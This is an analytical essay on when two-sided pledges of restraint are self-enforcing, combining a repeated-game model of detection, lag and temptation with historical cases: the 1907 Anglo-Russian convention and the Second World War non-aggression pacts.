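# Whether two-sided pledges to refrain from specified actions hold when the parties' interests conflict

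## What these pledges are and when keeping one pays

A restraint-only pledge is a mutual promise not to take specified actions. It doesn't require either party to do anything for the other, or set aside a territory or line of business that both must leave alone. Rival states have promised each other not to annex land, test weapons or steal trade secrets by hacking. Rival firms have promised not to recruit each other's engineers, and companies that train AI models have made such pledges about what they will build or release. These pledges are attractive because two parties that could never agree on a border or a payment may still agree that neither will take a particular action.

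A pledge matters only if a party has a competing interest, meaning something it wants and could get more easily by breaking the pledge. The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that a bargain needs a promise whenever its terms leave either side an incentive to cheat, and that a convincing promise is often hard to make. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. No firm wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody could sue would find no lender, because it could not bind itself to repay.

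Most restraint-only pledges have no outside enforcer. No court can compel a great power, and courts decline to enforce many agreements between competitors. Such a pledge has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest. Most of what follows tries to specify fairly precisely when that is the case.

### What sets the pledge apart

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives an example close to the pure type. Two powers leave each other's spy satellites alone, and each understands that if it shoots one down, it will lose its own. Neither pays the other or gives up anything it holds.

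A buffer zone is territory or activity between the parties that both must leave alone, so that their forces or interests do not meet. The standard example is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, the strip that both armies vacated in 1953. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that a state trying to establish a buffer zone can alarm others with a stake in the area. But buffer zones make breaches easy to see, because no soldier should be there. Parties to a restraint-only pledge need another way to make breaches visible.

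A settlement with positive terms obliges the parties to do something, such as pay, share information, settle a border or give aid. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, India and Pakistan divided a river system, India contributed to the cost of new canals in Pakistan, and both agreed to exchange data on the rivers. An alliance also obliges its members to act, but in response to an attack by an outsider. NATO members, for example, promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A unilateral promise binds only the person who makes it. Schelling's example, which he takes from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, is a dieter who tells friends about the diet so that backing out will be embarrassing. The friends promise nothing in return.

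A conditional pledge is a promise to refrain only as long as named others also refrain, which places it between a unilateral promise and a mutual one. When two parties each make a conditional pledge that names the other, the result is much the same as a two-sided pledge, even if they sign no common document. The best-known formal two-sided pledge is the non-aggression pact, a treaty in which states promise not to use force against each other.

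Real agreements rarely involve only two parties and only promises to refrain. The convention that Britain and Russia signed in 1907 combined promises about Tibet with a neutral zone in Persia. India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but they also exchange lists of those sites every year, as their agreement requires. Three states stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and advanced AI has more than three developers.

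These cases are still informative. When one treaty contains both a bare promise and a buffer zone, the same two governments faced both arrangements in the same years, so the character of the parties is unlikely to explain why one held better than the other. A small positive term, such as a list of sites, can show what the bare promise lacked. A pledge among many parties is also harder to sustain than a pledge between two. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word through a given year, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent with two parties and about 60 per cent with ten. A pledge that fails between two parties is therefore unlikely to succeed if more rivals join on the same terms.

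### The repeated game

In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel and both would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Jervis, who reprints the memorandum, notices that it never mentions a fourth possibility, that neither side builds, which is what a restraint-only pledge would commit them to.

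The four outcomes make up a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each party does better by cheating and both do worse if both cheat. Letters make it easier to handle:

- T is a party's payoff when it breaks the pledge alone.
- R is its payoff when both keep the pledge.
- P is its payoff when both break it.
- S is its payoff when it keeps the pledge and the other party breaks it.

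The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The temptation is T − R, the gain from breaking the pledge while the other side still keeps it. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cheating then earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player keeps the pledge, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player cheats. So each player cheats whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3.

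The assumption that R exceeds P is reasonable for many military matters and requires no goodwill. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argues that cooperating with a potential enemy to guard against surprise attack can improve a country's own military position. A general who cares only about national security might therefore favour it.

If the game is played only once, both players cheat. Repetition changes this, because a player can respond to a breach in a later round. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, even though every entrant knew the results of the first.

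He found the same pattern on the Western Front in the First World War. In the summer of 1915, soldiers who could easily have shelled the enemy's ration wagons left them alone, since the enemy could have done the same to theirs. Small units faced each other across the same ground for long periods, so a unit that broke the understanding would suffer retaliation. The soldiers showed this restraint even though no treaty bound them and their own commanders had ordered them to fight.

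Repetition helps only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they do know, neither has any reason to hold back in the final round. That removes any reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. As Axelrod (2000) explains, players who do not know when the game will end have an incentive and an opportunity to build cooperation on reciprocity.

Keeping the pledge pays only if the parties care enough about the future. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next period, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today, a payoff of 1 in the period after that is worth δ², and so on. δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. A party that discounts the future by 5 per cent a period and sees a 5 per cent chance each period that the relationship will end has a δ of about 0.9.

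Suppose now that a breach ends the pledge for good, so that once one side sees the other cheat, both cheat in every later period. Fearon adopts this severe rule for convenience and remarks that none of his substantive results depends on it. A party that keeps the pledge while the other keeps it receives R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

A party that breaks it receives T once. If the other side sees the breach at once and answers in the next period, the breaker receives P from then on, which brings its total to T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping pays if the former sum is at least as large as the latter:

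R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiply through by 1−δ and rearrange, and the condition becomes

**δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

With Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, so a party will keep its word if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. That is not a demanding requirement. S, the payoff from being cheated, does not appear in the condition because the calculation assumes that the other side is keeping the pledge.

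### Slow detection and uncertain detection

Few breaches come to light at once. The detection lag is the time between a breach and the other side's response to it. If the lag is L periods, the breaker collects T for L periods and only then falls to P. Its total is T(1−δᴸ)/(1−δ) + δᴸP/(1−δ), and the same rearrangement gives

**δᴸ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

Since δ is less than 1, δᴸ shrinks as L grows, so any pledge that carries a temptation to cheat will fail if the lag is long enough. Fearon derives the equivalent condition in continuous time, where the product of the discount rate and the lag must stay below a limit set by the payoffs. He notes that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem. Axelrod concludes that arms control agreements will be stable only if the parties can detect violations soon enough.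 He had believed that players should be slow to anger, but his tournaments convinced him that they should respond promptly, since letting a breach pass teaches the other side that breaching is worthwhile.

A lag assumes that the truth comes out eventually. Often it may not. Verification is any means by which one party checks whether the other is keeping the pledge, and most means of checking work only some of the time. So let q be the chance, in each period, that the other side catches a breach committed in that period. Consider a party that cheats once and then behaves. It gains T − R now. With probability q it is caught, and from the next period on it loses the difference between R and P for good, a loss worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. Keeping the pledge pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

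**q ≥ (1−δ)(T−R)/(δ(R−P)).**

The threshold is the same for a party that plans to keep cheating until someone notices. If q is 1, the formula reduces to the condition for a breach that is detected immediately.

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the required detection chance is (T−3)/18. The last column of the table applies only the lag condition, for a breach that is certain to be detected after L periods.

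| Payoff from breaking alone (T) | Temptation (T−R) | Detection chance needed per period | Longest lag at which keeping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 11% | 6 periods |
| 9 | 6 | 33% | 2 periods |
| 15 | 12 | 67% | 1 period |
| 21 | 18 | 100% | 1 period |
| 30 | 27 | no chance is high enough | even 1 period is too long |

At T = 5, a one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough to deter a breach, and a breach does not pay even if it goes unanswered for six periods. At T = 15, inspectors have to catch two breaches in three. Above T = 21, a party will break the pledge even if it is certain to be caught, because one period of unanswered advantage is worth more to it than everything it stands to lose afterwards.

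Verification cannot make a pledge hold once the temptation to break it is large enough. Inspectors can make detection certain, but they cannot take back what the breaker gains in the meantime. A faster response from the other side would help by reducing that gain.

What would rescue the pledge at T = 30? Certain detection is necessary but not enough, and something else has to move:

- The parties could care more about the future, with δ at 0.931 or above.
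- Keeping the pledge could be worth 3.9 a period to each of them where it was worth 3.
- A breakdown could leave each with 0 a period where it left them with 1.
- An outside authority could impose a penalty of 10 on a party caught cheating, payable in the next period.

All of these leave T unchanged and make a breach less attractive in other ways. Enforcement means anything that makes a party worse off for a breach, whether retaliation, loss of reputation or a penalty from a third party. Jervis reaches a similar list without algebra: restraint becomes more likely as the gains from mutual cooperation and the losses from mutual breakdown rise, and as the gains from exploiting the other side fall. In his examples of low gains from exploitation, a state may leave its neighbour's territory alone because the land lacks raw materials or because a garrison there would cost too much.

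The parties can also reduce the temptation to break a promise by dividing it into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who will each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither dares go first. If they send the money in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and both can see the value of continuing. A pledge of restraint can be divided in a similar way by forbidding the early steps as well as the final act. Schelling would penalise carrying weapons rather than using them, and would threaten a man who means to kick a dog with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. These steps do no harm in themselves, but they come sooner than the final act and are easier to see.

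The two parties usually differ, although the calculations so far have assumed they are alike. The condition must hold for each party separately, so whether the pledge lasts depends on the party with less to gain from it. With T = 15, a 67 per cent chance of detection was enough when the parties split the joint benefit of 6 equally. If one party instead receives 4 a period and the other 2, the first needs only a 41 per cent chance of detection to keep the pledge, but the second will cheat even if detection is certain. In Fearon's model, too, lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce. He adds that a state with little to lose from a breakdown is less willing to accept a poor deal. A pledge worded identically for both sides can still be very lopsided if one side wanted the forbidden thing far more than the other did.

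### Which pledges get made

Parties can make roughly this calculation before they sign. Fearon concludes that they have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect monitoring to fail. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, not negotiate at all, or "commit" to something vague for political purposes.

Fearon cites Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who think scholars have greatly exaggerated the fear of deliberate cheating. He also describes a wider school of scholars who hold that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement has had little to do with it. He contrasts them with George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states promise only as much as they expect to be able to enforce. If so, a good record of compliance mainly shows that states avoided promises that would be hard to enforce. This seems the better reading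 of the record. A pledge may have lasted thirty years because neither side much wanted to break it, so judging whether it restrained them requires knowing what each side wanted at the time.

A high δ makes a pledge easier to keep, but Fearon shows that it can also make an agreement harder to reach, since parties who expect to live with the terms for a long time have more reason to hold out for better ones. This may be less of a problem for restraint-only pledges than for most agreements, because the pledges contain fewer terms to negotiate.

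### What the model leaves out

*Fear of being cheated.* S, the payoff from being cheated, dropped out of the conditions because each party was sure of the other. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives rivals apart more strongly than anything else, and a small extension of the model supports him. Suppose T is again 5 and a party is unsure whether its rival will keep the pledge or cheat from the first day. If being cheated leaves the party with 0 for one period, it should keep the pledge if it sees at least a 6 per cent chance that its rival is honest. If being cheated means losing 50, that chance must be at least 76 per cent. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the two camps disagreed far more about S than about the Soviet Union's honesty. Opponents thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates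 thought catastrophe would be "all but certain".

In the model, the victim of a breach can retaliate as effectively afterwards as before. Fearon notes that Tit for Tat may fail where today's dealings change future bargaining power, because the shift can weaken retaliation. If a breach at T = 5, the mildest temptation in the table, strengthens the breaker so much that open hostility afterwards yields it 2.8 a period instead of 1, the required chance of detection rises above 100 per cent. Even certain detection would then not make keeping the pledge pay. Aims can also change. As Jervis says, governments cannot bind their successors, and even perfect inspection is no guarantee against intentions that a rival has yet to form. Inspection can still relieve immediate worries and give warning.

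*A single decisive prize.* Everything above assumes there is a next period. If a breach could win the whole contest, either through a surprise attack that disarms the other side or, in some models of competing AI companies, by reaching a decisive technology first, the retaliation may never come. It is more accurate to say that this game is no longer repeated than to represent it in the formulas with a very large T or a very small δ.

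*Ambiguous wording.* In the model, a party either keeps the pledge or breaks it, and everybody knows which. Schelling explains why this is hard to arrange in practice. Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. He argues that a limit of "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, whereas "no gas" needed no explanation. He makes the same point about the Korean War, in which the line between atomic weapons and all others held, and a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to maintain. Some conduct has no such clear line. If a country promises to encourage exports "as much as possible", nobody can say whether it has complied. In such cases, Schelling suggests, the parties may have to base the bargain on something observable, even if that is not what they care about.

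The analysis so far has assumed no false alarms. Suppose instead that in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and that the pledge then collapses permanently. Even if nobody cheats, the pledge will last only twenty periods on average. Honesty is also worth less, since an honest party may lose the pledge's benefits anyway. At T = 5, the detection chance needed to deter a breach rises from 11 to 21 per cent. At T = 15, a 67 per cent chance was enough without false alarms, but now even certain detection is not. Inspectors who raise more alarms in order to catch more cheats can therefore do harm. A gentler response rule would weaken this effect, and Axelrod found that forgiveness was among the qualities of successful programs. He advises responding to suspected probes quickly but in moderation.

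*Disputes over other matters.* Rivals usually have more than one quarrel, so if one party values a pledge highly, the other can threaten to abandon it unless it gets its way on something else. Jervis gives the example of the French president Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions from his partners in the Common Market by threatening to break it up. A crisis elsewhere may also damage the relationship so badly that mutual restraint is worth little to either side. In the notation, R falls even though nothing about the subject of the pledge has changed.

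Historians cannot get the values of T or δ from a treaty, and the figures above are only illustrations. The model is useful because it helps an investigator decide what to look for. Five questions cover most of this, and they apply equally to a convention between empires and a statement by an AI company.

1. What was forbidden? The answer includes how clear the line was, and whether the parties added a buffer zone or a positive term.
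2. What interest pulled against it? This is the temptation, and it may have differed greatly between the two sides or grown after they signed.
3. Could a breach be seen? Both the likelihood of detection and the detection lag matter here, as does the risk of a false alarm.
4. What would a breach cost? Retaliation counts only if the injured side would still have been able to carry it out, and a third party may have stood ready to impose a penalty.
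5. How did it end? Some pledges ended in open breach, while others lapsed, gave way to a fuller agreement or are still in force, and a pledge that nobody had reason to break proves little by surviving.

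## Britain and Russia in Tibet, Afghanistan and Persia after 1907

On 31 August 1907 Britain and Russia signed one convention covering Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, which lay between their Asian empires. They had been rivals there for most of a century. But Russia had just lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution, and British ministers who feared Germany wanted an understanding with Russia. The historian Firuz Kazemzadeh notes in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907* that in more than a year of talks neither power told any of the three countries what it was deciding about them.

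The two governments chose a different arrangement for each country. Much of the convention concerns concessions, which are rights to build or run such things as railways, banks and telegraphs. The main terms in the official text, the UK Treaty Series' *Convention between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1907), were these:

| | Tibet | Afghanistan | Persia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia promised | Not to interfere, send representatives to Lhasa or seek concessions, and to negotiate only through China | To treat the country as outside its sphere, send no agents and conduct political relations through Britain | Not to seek concessions in the south-east |
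| Britain promised | The same | Not to change the country's political status or use its influence there against Russia | Not to seek concessions in the north |
| Still allowed | Direct dealings by British trade agents, and by Buddhists on religious matters | Local, non-political dealings between Russian and Afghan frontier officials | Concessions for both powers in the region between |

The Tibetan part consists almost entirely of pledges to refrain from specified actions. The main exception is that Britain reaffirmed an earlier undertaking to leave the Chumbi Valley, a strip of Tibet that its troops were holding until an indemnity was paid off. In separate notes, the two governments also agreed to keep scientific missions out of Tibet for three years.

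Persia's middle region soon became known as the neutral zone, though the convention does not use that name. Each power agreed not to oppose the other's concessions there without prior arrangement. Both were therefore free to seek concessions, so the region was not a true buffer zone. Tibet, which both had to leave alone, was much closer to one.

### Persia

Russia wanted more in Persia than in Tibet or Afghanistan, and could get it more easily because it shared a long frontier with Persia and had a railway running up to it. In a House of Lords debate in July 1913, Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India and a fierce critic of the 1907 convention, estimated that the Russian sphere covered more than half of Persia and the British sphere about a sixth (Hansard, 1913). British negotiators had asked only for what the Indian Army could protect. Most British trade and the British telegraph line were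 in the remaining third.

The Persian articles limited concessions and the control of revenues but did not ban troops. The only general restraint was in the preamble, where the two powers recorded that they had "mutually engaged to respect the integrity and independence of Persia".

Late in 1911 Russia issued an ultimatum demanding that Persia dismiss W. Morgan Shuster, an American who was reorganising its finances. Shuster left, and the Persian government dissolved parliament. One peer who had been in Tehran told the Lords that Shuster's offence was that he was succeeding, and he accused the British government of joining the campaign against him. In December 1911 Russia assured Britain that its military measures in Persia were "purely provisional". Curzon put the number of Russian troops in the north at 3,000 then and 17,500 by July 1913. When Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary,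 asked in January 1913 whether some could leave, Russia replied that it could not reduce their number or set a date for doing so.

An army of that size was impossible to overlook, but Britain had no response it was willing to use. Kazemzadeh, who thinks Russia violated the letter and spirit of the convention almost from the day it was signed, argues that only fear of Germany can explain British passivity. If he is right, retaliating would have harmed Britain more than the breach did, and Russia had little reason to fear retaliation.

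The government's spokesman in the Lords disputed part of this picture, saying that Persia was in a bad state but not materially worse than before 1907. Lord Lansdowne, a former foreign secretary who thought the convention a bad bargain, also conceded that Russian predominance in the north had older causes, including the railway. This suggests that the convention failed to restrain Russia but did not cause its predominance in the north.

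The neutral zone did not keep Britain out either. Britain sent Indian troops there, paid for a Persian police force under Swedish officers and backed a British syndicate's plans for a railway. Curzon called the zone "a diplomatic fiction" and wanted the government to admit it. Yet the zone had some effect. The government's spokesman objected to putting British officers in charge of a Persian force partly because Russia would probably resent their presence in the zone.

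The two powers eventually divided the neutral zone by agreement. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Agreement of 1919*, a secret wartime deal of 18 March 1915 promised Constantinople to Russia and allowed Britain to absorb the neutral zone into its own sphere. The history project Away from the Western Front adds that Isfahan went to Russia instead. A British memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library shows that officials had hoped to gain both Isfahan and Yazd, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to keep Isfahan to protect Russian trade from British merchants.

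### Afghanistan

Under the convention's Afghan terms, Russia gave up political contact with neighbouring Afghanistan, and in return Britain promised not to turn the country against Russia. Kazemzadeh considers this part of the convention a British victory. The terms were supposed to take effect only when the Amir, Afghanistan's ruler, consented. He never did, but both powers treated them as binding.

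Russia's competing interest was water from the Heri-Rud, which flows past the Afghan city of Herat towards Transcaspia, then a Russian province that needed the water for irrigation. In June 1914 Sazonov was still willing to reaffirm that Afghanistan lay outside Russia's political sphere. But he wanted Britain to promise not to support British railways, irrigation works or privileged enterprises in the north of Afghanistan, and he insisted that "the north" include Herat. The British ambassador, Sir George Buchanan, had the impression that the Russians would soon "take the law into their own hands" if the Afghans went on diverting the rivers.

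A breach in Afghanistan would have been easy to recognise, because the pledge barred all Russian agents. Britain would probably have responded to one. It had tolerated a Russian army in northern Persia, but Buchanan told Sazonov that it could never give a promise implying it had lost interest in Herat. The dispute was still unsettled when the world war began. A wartime British draft notes Russia's declaration that it had no political interest in Afghanistan, and proposes a technical commission on the rivers after the war. On this evidence, the Afghan pledge was holding, but it was under strain from a dispute it made no provision for.

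### Tibet

In 1904 a British military expedition marched to Lhasa and imposed a treaty, so Britain had the means to do what it renounced in 1907. It had less reason to, because it already had much of what it wanted. Miele's *Mongolian Independence and the British* describes how the 1904 treaty barred any foreign power from acquiring Tibetan territory, sending agents or intervening without British consent. In 1906 Britain promised China that it would neither annex Tibetan territory nor interfere in Tibet's administration. The 1907 pledge to Russia repeated much of this.

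Russia had even less at stake. It shared no border with Tibet, and one British diplomat estimated that fewer than 600,000 of its 128 million subjects were Buddhists. In 1906 a Buddhist monk from Siberia asked Tsar Nicholas II to defend Tibet against the British, and the tsar explained how difficult things were after Russia's defeat by Japan.

Both sides kept their word for the first few years. Britain left the Chumbi Valley in February 1908, after China had paid the indemnity on Tibet's behalf. Then in 1910 Chinese troops entered Lhasa, and the Dalai Lama, Tibet's religious and political leader, fled to India. Britain and Russia had promised each other to stay out of Tibet, but China had made no such promise to either. They had also recognised China's suzerainty, meaning its authority over Tibet's foreign relations, and agreed to negotiate with Tibet only through China. Curzon complained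 that ministers had expected this suzerainty to remain vague, while China set about turning it into full sovereignty.

The Chinese revolution of 1911 reversed the position. The Chinese garrison mutinied, and the Dalai Lama returned to Lhasa in June 1912 and declared Tibet's independence early in 1913. Mongolia had already broken away from China and signed an agreement with Russia, and was reported to have made a treaty with Tibet. British officials now worried that Russian influence would reach Lhasa through Mongolia. In a March 1913 letter quoted by Miele, Walter Langley of the Foreign Office wrote that these events had "distinctly altered the status quo in Thibet".

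At a conference that opened at Simla in India in October 1913, Britain negotiated a new convention with Tibet and China. The draft would have allowed Britain to seek concessions in Tibet and to send its trade agent to Lhasa. Britain had promised Russia that it would do neither, so it needed Russia's consent. Buchanan explained that Britain had cut its demands to a minimum so that Russia would have no cause to ask for anything in return.

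Sazonov's terms are in a telegram of 19 May 1914 in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 2696/1914 Pt 1 'Tibet Convention Persia and Afghanistan Conversations with Russia'* (1914). Britain would publicly promise not to use its new rights in Tibet without Russian agreement, but Russia would secretly promise not to object when Britain used them. In exchange, Britain would accept the restrictions in northern Afghanistan. Sazonov also warned that he would ask for fuller recognition of Russia's position in northern Persia. He said Britain was "virtually tearing up" the Tibetan agreement and giving nothing in return.

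In his reply of 22 May, Grey declined the secret notes for the time being and said Britain would treat the 1907 convention as fully in force until the two governments reached an understanding. China then refused to sign the new convention because of a dispute over Tibet's boundaries. On 3 July the British and Tibetan delegates initialled it without China. A week later Grey told Buchanan to assure Russia that Britain would not act on any clause contrary to the 1907 terms without first consulting the Russian government.

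None of the three arrangements lasted long after the Russian empire fell. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks published secret diplomatic papers, some of which exposed the talks about northern Afghanistan. The Soviet government repudiated the whole convention in 1918.

### Good design or low stakes?

The pledge on Tibet may have held because it was well drafted. It banned both representatives at Lhasa and concessions outright, rather than limiting their number or size. Or it may have held because neither side wanted much there.

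Britain and Russia promised to respect Tibet's "territorial integrity" and affirmed nearly the same thing for Persia, yet Russia later had 17,500 soldiers in Persia. This suggests that wording alone does not make a pledge hold. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Persian pledge was in the preamble, which is weaker than an article, and the Persian text had no equivalent of the Tibetan ban on interference in internal administration.

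Tibet is more revealing when followed over time, because the wording of the pledge stayed the same while the interests changed. The pledge caused no friction as long as Britain wanted little there, but within two years of the Chinese collapse, Britain was trying to renegotiate it. Sazonov seems to have valued the pledge mainly as a bargaining chip, and he was ready to sign away the substance of Russia's rights in Tibet as soon as he could get something for them elsewhere.

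Britain asked Russia before acting in Tibet. Tibet was willing to accept a British agent at Lhasa and China had not objected to the relevant clause, but Grey accepted that the 1907 convention also required Russia's consent. The convention's clear wording helped, since nobody could argue that it permitted an agent at Lhasa. Britain's need for Russian friendship in Europe was probably a stronger reason for its restraint, and also led it to overlook Russian breaches in Persia.

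Britain kept the promises that Russia could easily check, but stretched its promise to negotiate with Tibet only through China, which Russia could not easily check. In a part of his 10 July telegram marked for Buchanan alone, Grey reported that the British and Tibetan delegates had declared the new convention binding on their two governments. That separate declaration is hard to reconcile with the promise. Britain had also privately assured the Tibetans that it would help them obtain arms from India if China attacked.

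Historians disagree about what drove British policy in these years. Alastair Lamb, in *The McMahon Line*, stressed relations between China and India. Klein (1971), in *The Anglo-Russian Convention and the Problem of Central Asia, 1907–1914*, argues that anxiety about Russia led Britain to attempt a "veiled protectorate" in Tibet after 1912. Lamb's account implies that China upset an otherwise sound pledge, while Klein's implies that the pledge had failed at its main task, because Britain still did not trust Russia to stay away. Langley's letter supports Klein, but Grey's haste in May 1914 came from fear of new fighting between Tibet and China. Britain faced both pressures, and Russia would not have had such an opening without the Chinese collapse.

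### What three places can show about buffer zones

Britain and Russia divided Persia into zones because both wanted a great deal there, and they could agree to stay out of Tibet because neither wanted much from it. The type of agreement therefore varied with the temptation to break it, and three cases are too few to separate the two effects or to show that abstention works and zones fail. The places also differed in their distance from Russia and in whether a local government could keep order.

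Persia's middle region was open to both powers, so it did not test a true buffer zone. The arrangement was weak because neither power could treat the other's arrival as a breach, and each had more to protect with every new railway or police post it built. Tibet is better evidence about buffer zones, and the trouble there began with a third power that had not promised to stay out.

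## Non-aggression pacts: two wartime cases and the statistics

States that sign a non-aggression pact promise not to attack each other, whereas Britain and Russia in 1907 mostly promised to keep out of third countries. Lanoszka (2025), in *Non-aggression pacts*, dates the first treaty with that name to 1925, when the Soviet Union and Turkey signed one. He argues that the idea made little sense before the First World War, when rulers and lawyers still treated war as a legitimate instrument of policy.

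Two of the most important pacts of the Second World War involved the Soviet Union. Germany broke the first after 22 months. The second, with Japan, lasted more than four years before the Soviet Union broke it, even though each party was at war with the other's allies for most of that time.

### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939–1941

On 23 August 1939 the German and Soviet foreign ministers, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a ten-year treaty in Moscow. Each government promised not to attack the other, support a third power at war with it, or join any group of powers aimed at it. They also agreed, in an article reproduced in *Allying for Peace* (Long, Nordstrom and Baek, 2007), to settle disputes through "friendly exchange of opinion" or, if necessary, arbitration commissions. Unlike several earlier Soviet pacts, the treaty had no clause letting a party withdraw if the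 other attacked a third country.

A secret protocol to the German-Soviet pact placed Finland, Estonia, Latvia and the Romanian province of Bessarabia in the Soviet sphere, and divided Poland along its rivers. A month later the two governments moved most of Lithuania into the Soviet sphere in exchange for a larger German share of Poland. Under trade agreements, the Soviet Union also sent Germany oil, grain and manganese in return for machinery and arms. The promise not to attack was therefore part of a larger bargain over territory and goods.

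In August 1939 both sides had good reason to keep the pact. Hitler wanted land in the east, including Soviet land, but he was about to invade Poland and did not want to fight the Soviet Union at the same time. Stalin, whose troops were already fighting Japan on the Mongolian border, was also negotiating with Britain and France. They could offer him little except a share in a war against Germany, while Hitler offered him territory and time.

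After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Hitler had less reason to keep the pact. At the end of July he told his commanders that he meant to destroy the Soviet Union the following spring. The two governments were also quarrelling over places that the protocol had not clearly covered, and in November Molotov went to Berlin and pressed for German troops to leave Finland. Hitler signed the invasion order on 18 December. He expected to win within months, so the threat of Soviet retaliation did little to deter him.

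The partition had also removed the buffer of Poland and the Baltic states, which lay between the two armies in the summer of 1939. A year later the armies faced each other across a common border, which made a surprise attack much easier for either side.

Stalin's own agents and the British government warned him that an attack was coming, and Germany could not hide some three million soldiers. But he doubted that Hitler would open a second front before defeating Britain, he expected demands before any attack, and he suspected the British of trying to draw him into the war. German officials encouraged these doubts by spreading innocent explanations for the troop movements. The pact itself was little help to Stalin, because it did not forbid either side to mass troops on its own side of the border. If it had followed Schelling's advice to forbid the early steps as well as the final act, and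 had limited forces near the border, Moscow would have had a breach to protest against months before the invasion.

Germany attacked early on 22 June 1941, while Soviet deliveries were still crossing the border. It destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day and took about three million prisoners by the end of the year. Hitler planned the attack to leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate, and he came close to succeeding. The eventual Soviet victory is therefore weak evidence about whether the prospect of retaliation could have restrained him.

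### The Soviet Union and Japan, 1941–1945

The Soviet Union and Japan signed their neutrality pact on 13 April 1941, ten weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Each promised to respect the other's territory and to stay neutral if third powers went to war with the other. The pact was to run for five years from ratification and renew automatically unless one side gave a year's notice. In a declaration issued the same day, Japan promised to respect the territory of Mongolia, a Soviet client state, and the Soviet Union promised the same for Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan had set up in Manchuria.

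The agreement was close to a pledge of restraint alone. The two governments set up no empty zone and did not divide anyone else's land. The main promise to take action was in a side letter, in which Japan promised to settle the closure of its oil and coal concessions on northern Sakhalin. It did not do so until March 1944.

Part of the Japanese army hoped to seize eastern Siberia from the Soviet Union, and Stalin wanted to recover southern Sakhalin, which Russia had lost to Japan in 1905. Both countries had also recently seen how damaging a war between them could be, when Soviet tanks routed a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border, in August 1939.

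Japan was the first to consider breaking the pact. As soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the Japanese foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, who had signed the pact himself, urged his government to attack the Soviet Union too. At a conference before the emperor on 2 July, the president of the Privy Council argued that nobody would call this treachery, given the Soviet Union's own record. The leaders present decided to expand southwards and to attack in the north only if the German campaign created a good enough opening. The army built up its forces in Manchuria to about 700,000 men, but in August it abandoned the idea of attacking that year. The Soviet Union had withdrawn fewer troops from the Far East than Japanese planners had hoped, and an American oil embargo had made securing oil from the Dutch East Indies more urgent than attacking Siberia.

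Stalin learned of this decision in September from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo. He moved divisions west to fight the Germans but kept well over half a million soldiers in the Far East throughout the war.

From December 1941 Japan was fighting the United States and Britain, and the Soviet Union was fighting Germany. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union could sustain a second major war. Stalin refused American requests for bomber bases in Siberia and interned American airmen who landed on Soviet territory after raiding Japan. Japan let Soviet ships carry American supplies to Vladivostok, despite German complaints. About half the tonnage the United States sent to the Soviet Union during the war went by this route. The supplies helped defeat Japan's main ally, but sinking the ships might have led the Soviet Union to give American bombers bases within easy reach of Tokyo.

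In the notation of the repeated game, the temptation T − R was close to zero or even negative for both sides, since a breach could hardly have gone unanswered and even a successful one would have tied down armies that each side needed elsewhere. The pact itself probably did not add very much. The Japanese leaders who wanted war in 1941 did not treat it as an obstacle, and those who prevailed over them had military reasons. But the pact set out what each side expected of the other and gave both governments a respectable reason for refusing their allies.

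These conditions were temporary. In 1943 Stalin told his allies that he would join the war against Japan once Germany was beaten, and at Yalta in February 1945 they promised him concessions in return, including southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands. On 5 April Molotov gave notice that the Soviet Union would not renew the pact. When the Japanese ambassador pressed him, he agreed that it would remain in force until April 1946.

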